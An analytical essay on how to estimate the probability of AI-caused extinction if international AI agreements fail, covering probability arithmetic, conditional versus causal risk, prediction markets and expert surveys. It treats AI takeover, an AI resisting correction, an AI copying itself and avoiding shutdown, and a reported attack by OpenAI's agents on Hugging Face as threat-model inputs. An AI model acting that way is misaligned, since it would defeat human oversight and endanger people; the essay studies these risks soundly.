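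Arguments for high risk can go wrong in a similar way. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a forum writer called TFD points out that small overestimates add up in a disjunctive argument, one with many routes to disaster. If ten routes each carry a 3% risk and no two can happen together, the total risk is 30%. Putting each at 6% might seem a small mistake, but it raises the total to 60%. TFD notes that people rarely do this sum and just say that the case is disjunctive, so nobody can check the figures.

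A list of things that must go right can also exaggerate the danger if it treats them as independent when one success makes the others more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is unusually competent, in which case each of three necessary tasks has a 90% chance of success, and that otherwise each has a 30% chance. Each task then has a 42% chance overall, and multiplying the three as if they were independent gives a 7% chance of survival. The correct figure is about 17%.

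Soares accepts this point, and also that a very good technical solution could make up for badly run organisations. He says that his chance of being wrong about humanity's competence sets a minimum on the chance of survival, however many problems he lists. But he thinks he is unlikely to be wrong, partly because the US government responded to COVID-19 by banning private tests.

Some calculations combine necessary steps with alternative routes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses this formula for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment:

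p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance that AI capable of transforming the economy arrives, and *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over. *p*₃ is the chance that it is badly aligned, and *p*₄ is the chance that it resists correction if it is not badly aligned. These last two problems are separate routes to disaster. If all four probabilities are 50%, the total risk is 18.75%, a third of which comes from the second route.

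When people know very little, the way they divide up the possibilities can determine their estimate of the risk. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a model in which several layers of protection must all fail before disaster strikes. It argues that someone with no idea whether the layers will hold should expect a higher risk than first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another. For example, someone who knows nothing about AI might give each of four layers a 50% chance of failing, which makes the risk about 6%. But if each layer matters only when the one before it has failed, there are five possible endings: one of the four layers saves humanity, or none does. The same person could treat those five endings as equally likely, which makes the risk 20%.

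### When most plausible worlds are safer than the average

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, made a different case for lower estimates in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject to estimate the probability of each step on a list much like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents human-level AI. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance that AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe.

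Bates then simulated 5,000 possible worlds, each time picking one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplying the answers. About half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more.

Most worlds came out safer than the average because one low probability reduces a product by more than a high probability can offset. If four steps are each 60% likely, a fifth is 10% likely and a sixth is certain, the product is about 1.3%. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean, which gives more weight to very low risks than an ordinary average does.

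Critics objected to the choice of average. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the chance of disaster is 25%, and a sensible person would bet accordingly. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. In Bates's simulation, the ordinary average across all worlds is about 9.6%. The 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points of that, which alone is more than 1.6%.

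Bates replied that any single average hides what matters most. If a homeowner learns that the yearly risk of fire is either 1% or 50%, depending on which electrician did the wiring, the most useful thing to do is find out who the electrician was. Bates would likewise spend more on finding out whether we live in a dangerous world or a safe one.

Another objection was that the simulation mixes answers from people with different views. If one person gave every step 10% and another gave every step 99%, their overall risks would be close to zero and about 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picked each of the six answers at random from one or the other, the average would fall to under 3%. The real survey answers were much less extreme, but the effect was still large. When Bates kept each person's answers together, the ordinary average was about 17% instead of 9.6%. Bates considered this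 difference tolerable in a subject where estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

The conditional claim is about a single probability, so the number to compare with one half is the ordinary average. The spread still matters, because if half of all plausible worlds have a risk below 3%, the rest must average more than 97% for the overall risk to exceed one half. Few people who accept that half the plausible worlds are that safe would be so sure of extinction in the rest.

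### What the conditional claim requires

Most of these figures include disempowerment, but the conditional claim is only about extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that extinction needs its own argument, even after one has shown that a catastrophe is likely. It also warns that a single multiplication can hide differences between the ways a disaster might happen.

A simple calculation is still useful if its assumptions are clear. Assume that AI causes extinction only through a takeover. Let *b* be the chance that somebody builds superintelligence if states fail to agree, *t* the chance that it then takes over, and *d* the chance that everyone dies after a takeover. Then

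P(*E*|*F*) = *b* × *t* × *d*

If *b* is 0.9, the conditional claim is true only if *t* × *d* is greater than 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

| Chance that everyone dies after a takeover (*d*) | Chance of takeover (*t*) must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 70% | 79% |
| 60% | 93% |
| 50% | Impossible |
| 25% | Impossible |

If *d* is 50%, the chance of extinction is only 45% even if superintelligence is certain to take over once built. Somebody could therefore think that superintelligence is 90% likely to take over once built, which puts the chance of a takeover at 81% if coordination fails, and still have to reject the conditional claim.

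MIRI's figure of more than 90% is much more demanding. For three equal probabilities to multiply to 90%, each must be about 97%.

Other routes to extinction would slightly lower the threshold for *t* × *d*. If deliberate misuse of AI and a gradual loss of control together added five percentage points to the total probability, *t* × *d* would have to exceed only 0.5. With *d* at 50%, the total would then be exactly one half, not above it, even if takeover were certain.

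### The input that moves the answer most

Raising any one of the three inputs by a tenth raises the probability of extinction by a tenth, so the most important input is the one on which estimates differ by the largest factor. The table starts from *b* = 90%, *t* = 70% and *d* = 60%, which give a 38% chance of extinction, and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Range | Chance of extinction |
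|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence gets built (*b*) | 70% to 100% | 29% to 42% |
| It takes over (*t*) | 45% to 90% | 24% to 49% |
| Everyone then dies (*d*) | 25% to 90% | 16% to 57% |

The range for *b* is only illustrative. The range for *t* runs from Greenblatt's estimate for a full-speed race to Kokotajlo's. The range for *d* runs from Greenblatt's 25% to a figure for someone who largely accepts MIRI's argument. The chance that everyone dies after a takeover, *d*, affects the answer most and is the only input that can raise it above one half on its own.

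Using all the low values gives 8%, and using all the high ones gives 81%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that policymakers needn't ask for a single probability when there is so little evidence. The range of 8 to 81% describes people's disagreement more fairly than the single figure of 38%.

Anyone who considers disempowerment as bad as extinction can leave out *d*, and the probability of takeover then matters most. Much of the disagreement about that probability concerns whether people would be able to correct their mistakes. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will first fail in ways that people can contain, for instance by stealing money or seizing infrastructure. Companies might then recall products, and governments might pass laws or even reach international agreements. Soares expects governments to waste such warnings.

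Soares also expects dangerous abilities to appear more abruptly. He argues that an AI that gets 90% of the way to designing microscopic machines does not gain 90% of their power. Carlsmith answers that many technologies work badly at first and then improve. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years for one to cross the Atlantic.

Bates's survey found a similar split. Respondents who called themselves experts gave an average chance of 76% that an AI with the power to do great damage would go on to disempower nearly everyone, compared with 57% for the whole group. Bates thought this difference accounted for almost all of the gap between the experts' overall risk of 29.6% and the group's 18.7%. But changing only that answer from 57% to 76% raises the group's overall risk to about 25%, so it explains a little over half of the gap.

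Disagreement about *d* is harder to resolve because *d* depends on the motives of a system that nobody has built. Greenblatt's low figure in the Redwood Research notes depends on most such systems caring at least slightly about human survival, which his critics doubt.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin questions how people would die. Greenblatt thinks industrial growth might kill people as a by-product, but Levin expects people to fight back unless the AI disempowered everyone almost instantly. He therefore thinks a takeover would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone. If he is right, whether humanity survives may depend largely on how the AI takes control, since an AI that had to fight for control would have more reason to kill the survivors than one that gained it quietly.

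## The difference between what failure predicts and what it causes

A probability of extinction given failed coordination could be high for reasons that have little to do with the failure. Anyone who says that failure *makes* extinction more likely than not is making a claim about cause and effect, and needs a different number. Three probabilities are easy to confuse here:

- The overall risk, P(*E*), covers every future, with or without an agreement.
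- The risk given failure, P(*E*|*F*), covers only the futures in which coordination fails, for whatever reason. The conditional claim, as worded, puts this above one half.
- The risk under imposed failure, P(*E*|do(*F*)), is what the risk would be if something made coordination fail and changed nothing else beforehand. "Failure makes extinction more likely than not" puts this above one half.

Statisticians write "do" to distinguish making something happen from observing it. Storms are more likely when a barometer's needle falls, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one.

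If companies race harder because talks have failed, the extra danger is part of the effect of failure. An estimate of that effect should hold fixed only what was already true before the failure, such as how hard alignment is.

### Which number a forecast gives

Most published forecasts are of the overall risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, including about 3 percentage points from AI.

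Writers sometimes add a condition that was not part of the forecasts they cite. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) refers to a substantial probability of extinction "given unrestricted continued development" and cites a survey of AI researchers and a 2023 public statement. But the survey questions were about future AI advances in general, and the 2023 statement included no probability. A researcher who answered 10% while expecting governments to step in might give a much higher figure if told to assume they would not.

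In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. This allows for the possibility that "we get our act together", and he says his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares humanity's course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and expects people to remove one before pulling the trigger. With six chambers, two bullets mean a risk of about one in three.

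Both figures cover all causes, including engineered pandemics, and count catastrophes that leave survivors, so neither is the risk of extinction without an AI treaty. Business as usual also rules out much more than a treaty, because it means that concern about these risks and the resources devoted to them stay at today's level. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) that AI contributed about 10 percentage points of the overall risk. If business as usual doubled that as well, it would be about 20%. Removing only international coordination should then give a risk between 10% and 20%, since people could still respond in other ways.

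Business as usual is also harder to define for AI than for climate change. Scientists can project carbon emissions in a world with no climate policy. But AI companies do some alignment work just to make products that follow users' instructions, so it is not obvious how much safety work business as usual includes.

Small differences in wording can change whether a person estimates what an event predicts or what it causes. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, quotes two examples from Ord. Ord asks readers how much of the risk would disappear "if you knew" that the great powers would not go to war over the next century, and suggests about a tenth. Knowing this would also be evidence that governments were getting on well, which would be reassuring about other dangers too. For climate change, Ord instead estimated the effect of removing the problem. He imagined a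 century in which it "wasn't an issue" and guessed that this would lower the total risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

### When failure looks less harmful than it is

An estimate of risk can change because the risk itself has changed or because we have learned more about it. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* illustrates both with climate change. People have lowered the risk by emitting less carbon than they would have under business as usual. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range for how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made extreme warming less likely in their estimates, although the climate's actual sensitivity had not changed.

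The failure of AI talks could both raise the danger and be evidence of how dangerous the world already was. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, there is a 60% chance that alarming incidents push states to coordinate. If it is easy, there are fewer incidents and the chance is 20%. Without coordination, the risk of extinction is 80% if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy. With coordination, those risks fall to 30% and 5%.

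In a set of 1,000 imagined worlds, alignment is hard in 500. States coordinate in 300 of those (60%) and fail in 200. Alignment is easy in the other 500, where states coordinate in 100 and fail in 400. Multiplying the size of each of these four groups by its extinction risk gives the number of worlds that end in extinction.

| | Alignment hard | Alignment easy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States fail to coordinate | 160 of 200 | 40 of 400 | 200 of 600 |
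| States coordinate | 90 of 300 | 5 of 100 | 95 of 400 |

The risk given failure is therefore 200/600, or about 33%, and the risk given success is 95/400, or about 24%, a gap of roughly 10 percentage points. The overall risk is 295/1,000, or 29.5%.

To find the effect of coordination, make every world fail and then make every world succeed, leaving alignment hard in half of them each time:

P(*E*|do(*F*)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

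P(*E*|do(*C*)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

The causal effect is 45% minus 17.5%, or 27.5 percentage points, nearly three times the observed gap. The observed gap is smaller because alignment is hard in only a third of the worlds where states fail to coordinate, but in three-quarters of those where they succeed. Similarly, hospital patients die more often than people at home, even when treatment works, because they are sicker to begin with.

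If states respond strongly enough to danger, the comparison can even reverse. Suppose they coordinate 90% of the time when alignment is hard and 10% of the time when it is easy, with the same four risks. The risk is then 17% when they fail and 27.5% when they succeed, so a treaty would look harmful even though it lowers the risk whether alignment is hard or easy.

The difference can also decide whether a claim that the risk exceeds one half is true. Suppose the odds of coordination are the original ones, but the risks without it rise to 95% if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy. The risk given failure is then 45%, which makes the conditional claim false, even though the risk if failure were imposed is 57.5%.

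Someone as confident as MIRI that alignment is hard has little reason to worry about this difference, because they would learn almost nothing new about alignment from failure. If alignment is 90% likely to be hard in the original example, the risk is 67% given failure and 73% under imposed failure. If alignment is certain to be hard, both risks are 80%.

### When failure looks more harmful than it is

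A different hidden cause has the opposite effect. Careless governments may fail to reach an agreement and also regulate AI badly at home. Suppose governments are careful in half of 1,000 worlds and careless in the rest. Careful governments coordinate 60% of the time and careless ones 20%. Without coordination, the risk of extinction is 20% under careful governments and 70% under careless ones. Coordination lowers the risk to 10% under careful governments but only to 50% under careless ones, because they also enforce their treaties badly.

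| | Careful governments | Careless governments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States fail to coordinate | 40 of 200 | 280 of 400 | 320 of 600 |
| States coordinate | 30 of 300 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 400 |

The risk is about 53% given failure and 20% given success, a gap of 33 points. But if every world failed, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 45%. If every world succeeded, it would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 30%. Failure therefore raises the risk by 15 points, less than half the observed gap. The conditional claim is true in this example, but failure does not make extinction more likely than not, because the risk would be below 50% even if every world failed. Much of the danger comes from carelessness, which signing a treaty would not remove.

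Some hidden causes probably make failure look less harmful than it is, and others probably make it look more harmful. Diplomacy sped up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that alarm pushes states towards coordination, so failure may be more likely when the danger seems low. Similarly, if AI progress stalled, states might see no need for a treaty and humanity would survive anyway. In the other direction, a very fast advance would leave too little time for either diplomacy or alignment research, and President Trump has both opposed global rules and been reluctant to add guardrails at home. Nobody has measured which influence is stronger, so it is unclear whether the risk given failure is higher or lower than the risk under imposed failure.

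The 47-point gap in takeover risk between Lifland's full-speed race and verified international slowdown may also be partly due to governments being more careful in the slowdown scenario, rather than to the slowdown itself.

### Conditional prediction markets

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price reflects how likely traders think it is. In a conditional market, prices reflect what traders expect if another event happens first. *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) describes an example from the 2004 US presidential race. One contract paid a cent for each percentage point of the two-party vote the Democrats won, but only if they nominated John Edwards. Another paid in the same way for the Republicans' share against him. On 29 January the two cost 8.2 and 6.6 cents. Together they would pay a dollar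 if Edwards won the nomination and nothing if he lost, so their combined price of 14.8 cents implied that he had about a 15% chance of winning it. Dividing 8.2 by 14.8 gave an expected Democratic vote share of 55% with Edwards as the nominee. The same calculation for John Kerry, the favourite, gave 50%.

Edwards was behind, so to win the nomination he would have had to campaign very well or gain a lot of public sympathy. Either would also have helped him in the general election. The 55% applied to the sort of world in which he won the nomination, and the Democrats could not have created that world just by choosing him, so the figure doesn't show that they should have. A market on extinction given a treaty would likewise apply to the sort of world in which countries sign treaties.

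Dynomight made this objection in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, a response to futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to let conditional markets guide government decisions. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* recounts a later experiment with two coins that showed the problem in practice. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin. The organiser reveals which kind coin B is a day before trading ends, then flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds bets on the other.

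Coin A is the slightly better choice before the reveal, but traders pushed coin B's price far above coin A's. If coin B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and the traders would get their money back. Their bets would count only if it was the heads coin, and then they were sure to win.

Hanson accepts that such prices are badly biased. He says the bias arises when traders set a price, new information arrives, and somebody then makes a decision based on it. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends measuring prices just before an announced moment of decision, and either letting the decision-makers trade in the market or publishing what they know. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options.

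These remedies suit a company deciding whether to replace its chief executive, but they suit an AI treaty much less well, because governments will decide over several years while incidents and research keep changing their minds. Traders would set today's prices before governments got the information that shaped their decision, which is the order Hanson warns against.

Randomness would break the link between the decision and its hidden causes, as it does in medical trials. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels die less often, but they also tend to be thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin helps only a little. Hanson suggests that a government using futarchy could randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have adopted. If ordinary rejections were common, traders would need to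 bet specifically on the random ones, because the ordinary ones would still happen for reasons connected with the outcome.

Decision markets may also need some randomness in the decision itself to keep traders honest. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse decision. But no government would decide at random whether to sign a treaty on human survival, and nobody could repeat the trial.

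Wolfers and Zitzewitz propose looking for an event that changes the decision but affects the outcome in no other way. In 2004 bad economic news was hurting both American share prices and President Bush's chances of re-election. Because the two rose and fell together, some commentators concluded that his victory would raise shares by about 20%. On election day, leaked exit polls cut his chances by about 25 percentage points, and shares fell by 1%. Dividing the fall in shares by the fall in his chances implies that his victory would raise shares by about 4%. When the real results came in, his chances rose by 60 points and shares by 1.5%, which implies an effect of 2.5%.

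Traders could apply this to a treaty. Suppose an unrelated scandal forces out a minister who supports it, and the treaty becomes 10 percentage points less likely while the estimated risk of extinction rises by 2.75 points. This implies that the treaty would lower the risk by 2.75/0.10, or 27.5 points. But an error of one point in the estimated risk would change the answer by ten points, and the result applies only to worlds in which a scandal could decide whether the treaty is adopted.

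Extinction adds a problem that no prediction market design can solve, because nobody would be alive to be paid for a correct bet. Markets could at best price outcomes that people would survive, such as the number of serious AI incidents.

### How to word the question

Researchers can ask forecasters about cause and effect directly. An ordinary conditional question, by contrast, might read "If no international agreement limits the leading AI developers by 2035, what is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100?" Forecasters who answer it correctly will treat the failure as evidence about alignment and governments, so they will estimate the risk given failure.

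One way to estimate the risk under imposed failure is to ask about a failure that has an unrelated cause: "Suppose a dispute over fishing rights leads the United States and China to break off all AI talks in January 2027, and no agreement limits their leading developers before 2100. Assume that alignment is as hard, and governments as competent, as you now expect. What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100?" The cause must not affect the danger in any other way. A war over Taiwan would be a poor choice because it could also cut off the supply of advanced chips.

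A matching question should cover success and specify what the agreement contains. Otherwise one forecaster may have a full halt in mind and another a hotline. Both questions should also include an instruction to account for whatever would follow from the failure or the agreement, such as a faster race or a secret project.

Researchers could instead ask separately how likely alignment is to be hard, and how large the risk would be with and without coordination, both if alignment is hard and if it isn't. They could then weight the risk estimates by the present odds that alignment is hard, as in the calculation that gave 45%. This method corrects only for the hidden causes that researchers think to ask about.

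Another solution is for forecasters to compare the risk of extinction if a treaty narrowly fails with the risk if it narrowly passes. The US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds majority, so if all 100 senators vote, 67 must be in favour. A world in which an AI treaty gets 66 votes should be much like one in which it gets 67, apart from the treaty. The comparison would miss any effect of the treaty's chances on how other countries had prepared, and it would apply only to worlds where the vote was close.

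It would be useful to ask the same people both the ordinary question and the one about the fishing dispute. Someone with the beliefs in the alignment example would answer 33% to the first and 45% to the second. The 12-point difference would show how much they lowered their first answer because they took failure as a sign that alignment was easy.

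## How far expert estimates and past predictions of doom can be trusted

Thousands of people have answered survey questions about whether AI will cause human extinction. None of the main surveys included questions comparing the risk with and without an international agreement, so the results can't directly test the claim that failure to coordinate makes extinction more likely than not. They do show how many informed people are as pessimistic as the claim requires. Some respondents also made shorter-term predictions about AI, many of which can now be checked.

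### What AI researchers expect

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the answers a year later.

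Each person received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also estimated the probability that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction given as the example.

| Question | Answers | Median | Said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
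| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of such AI is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet researchers' median estimate for it was twice as high. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably caused the gap, perhaps because a named cause is easier to imagine. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Researchers estimated an even chance that machines could do every *task* by 2047, but every *job* only by 2116, although a job is a collection of tasks.

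A median of 5% also hides wide disagreement. The mean answer to the first question was 16%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so about one researcher in twenty gave 70% or more. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' agreement adds little evidence, because they probably learned from published surveys like this one.

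Scher and colleagues cite the 38% in the table's last row to support a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. The figure shows only that a large minority of researchers think the chance of an extremely bad outcome is at least one in ten, not that they expect one. The question they answered also did not mention misalignment.

It is also unclear how much of the risk survey respondents had in mind was extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says the share may be low, since some respondents wrote about other kinds of disaster in their comments.

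Critics have also questioned AI Impacts' motives and its choice of subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity, and reports the complaint that speculation about the future distracts from present harms such as discrimination. The survey would exaggerate the field's concern if worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts can answer this fairly well, because its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", it paid people to take part, and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

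That last result makes it unlikely that a few very worried respondents produced the 5%, but it also gives us less reason to trust the figure. If people who have barely thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, that answer probably depends little on expertise.

AI Impacts came closest to asking about coordination when it asked researchers what rate of global progress would make them most optimistic, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. An agreement that bound everyone would have roughly this effect. About 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development, although they were asked a different question.

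### Safety specialists and forecasters

People who work on AI risk give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication of their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave at least 70%. One put extinction itself below 10% and was more worried about disempowerment.

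The audience at a Harvard event on the subject was even more pessimistic. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. The organisers adapted AI Impacts' first question and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which may be the closest any of these surveys came to asking about AI that nobody restrains. But the audience had chosen to attend, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the added word.

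Forecasters with no special interest in AI give far lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting near-term events. Participants had a reason to persuade one another as well as to be accurate. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally.

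All these figures are overall risks so, as with Hubinger's estimate, someone who holds one of them can accept the conditional claim only if they put the chance of failure below twice that figure. The table applies this limit to each group's median and counts all disempowerment as extinction, which favors the claim.

| Group | Median risk | Failure of coordination must be less likely than |
|---|---|---|
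| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.8% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% | 6% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 10% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | 50% |

Hardly anyone who follows the diplomacy would say that failure is less than 10% likely. So the typical AI researcher's views in 2023 did not fit the conditional claim, and even the typical safety leader could accept it only if they thought coordination would probably succeed. Some people in both groups clearly could accept it. The calculation leaves out extinctions after 2100 for the groups that were asked only about the period up to then.

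The way a survey asks for a probability can affect the result as much as the choice of respondents. The institute showed one group the odds of some rare events (such as death by lightning, at about 1 in 300,000), then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their median for human extinction by 2100 was about 1 in 15 million. People who answered in percentages had a median of 5%, 750,000 times as high. AI Impacts points out that researchers have seen this effect only once, and doubts that anyone who types "5%" means a tiny fraction of 1%. That seems right, but answers that can change this much with how the question is asked can't reflect a settled belief.

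It would not be hard to ask experts how a treaty would affect the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) already reports a panel's estimates of many risks under different scenarios for AI progress. The panel thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050, though such an event could fall far short of extinction. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes a survey of American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and how to reduce them, and predicts contradictory answers but also some unexpected agreement. Two more questions, one about the risk with a specified agreement and one about the risk without it, would supply the missing comparison.

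### Why debate did not bring the two sides together

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 would move closer if they heard each other's reasons. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports the outcome for 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the participants' figures don't represent experts or superforecasters in general.

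The institute found that the worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics ended with 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected that finding out whether this had happened would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Each side could fit most of the likely news into what it already believed.

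The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result. The groups therefore disagreed more about how soon a disaster might happen and how bad it would be than about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

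The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence before expecting anything as unusual as extinction this century. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for many large mammals after humans reached their continents. Both starting points are reasonable, and we can't settle which to use by learning more facts about AI. But AI has changed quickly since 2023, which weakens the sceptics' assumption, at least for the technology itself.

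### The record on AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how participants did on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. They did badly on the AI questions, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that contest and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

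Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both groups overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that trends would continue, or even a rule that nothing would change.

On AI, though, language models did much better than both groups expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts had put the chances of the models scoring as high as they did at about 21%, 25% and 44% respectively, and superforecasters had put them at 9%, 7% and 20%.

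People who have repeatedly been surprised by how fast AI progresses should expect powerful AI sooner than their instincts suggest, and many have adjusted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months. If powerful AI comes sooner, the risk rises indirectly, because governments have less time to agree and researchers have less time to solve alignment.

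They are much weaker evidence about extinction. A score on a mathematics test doesn't show whether a superintelligence would try to take over, whether people could stop it, or whether it would leave anyone alive. Suppose a superforecaster's 0.38% estimate assumed that superintelligence had only a 20% chance of arriving this century. If its arrival were certain, the same reasoning would give 1.9%, which is five times higher but still far below one half.

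The institute also compared tournament participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of several long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. This removes the best reason for preferring the superforecasters' low figures, which is that they are better at forecasting, but it gives no reason to prefer the high ones. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and Jurkovic gives humanity even odds of being destroyed or disempowered by the end of that year.

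### Whether such probabilities are fit for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, argue that governments should not rely on probabilities of extinction at all. They consider three ways in which someone could justify a probability to people who doubt it:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of millions of similar drivers. There is no such reference class for superintelligence, because nothing sufficiently like it has happened before.
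- **An accepted theory.** Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Nobody has a comparable theory of what advanced AI will do.
- **A good record of judgment.** People might trust a forecaster who has often been right. But a record on elections or oil prices may not carry over to a unique event, and nobody can score enough forecasts of extinction to find out.

Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen if AI systems designed ever better successors.

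Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score even when people survive to check them. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. The chance that none of them happens is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. Seeing no disasters would therefore be only weak evidence for the second forecaster, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of ten. Extinction can happen only once, so forecasts of it can't be scored against even that many outcomes.

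Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, largely agrees that these estimates are unreliable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him as saying that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". He still gives one himself, of 10 to 20%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government can legitimately restrict people's freedom only if it gives them a justification they could reasonably be expected to accept, and that somebody else's gut feeling doesn't meet that standard. They still want governments to adopt policies that help across a range of possible levels of risk, including a negligible one, which is partly why they favour resilience.

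The most common reply is that people who refuse to give a number are still guessing. AI Impacts argues that policy decisions are already large bets about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide. A government that allows a race to superintelligence is acting as though the risk is too small to justify stopping the race, even if it has never written down a probability.

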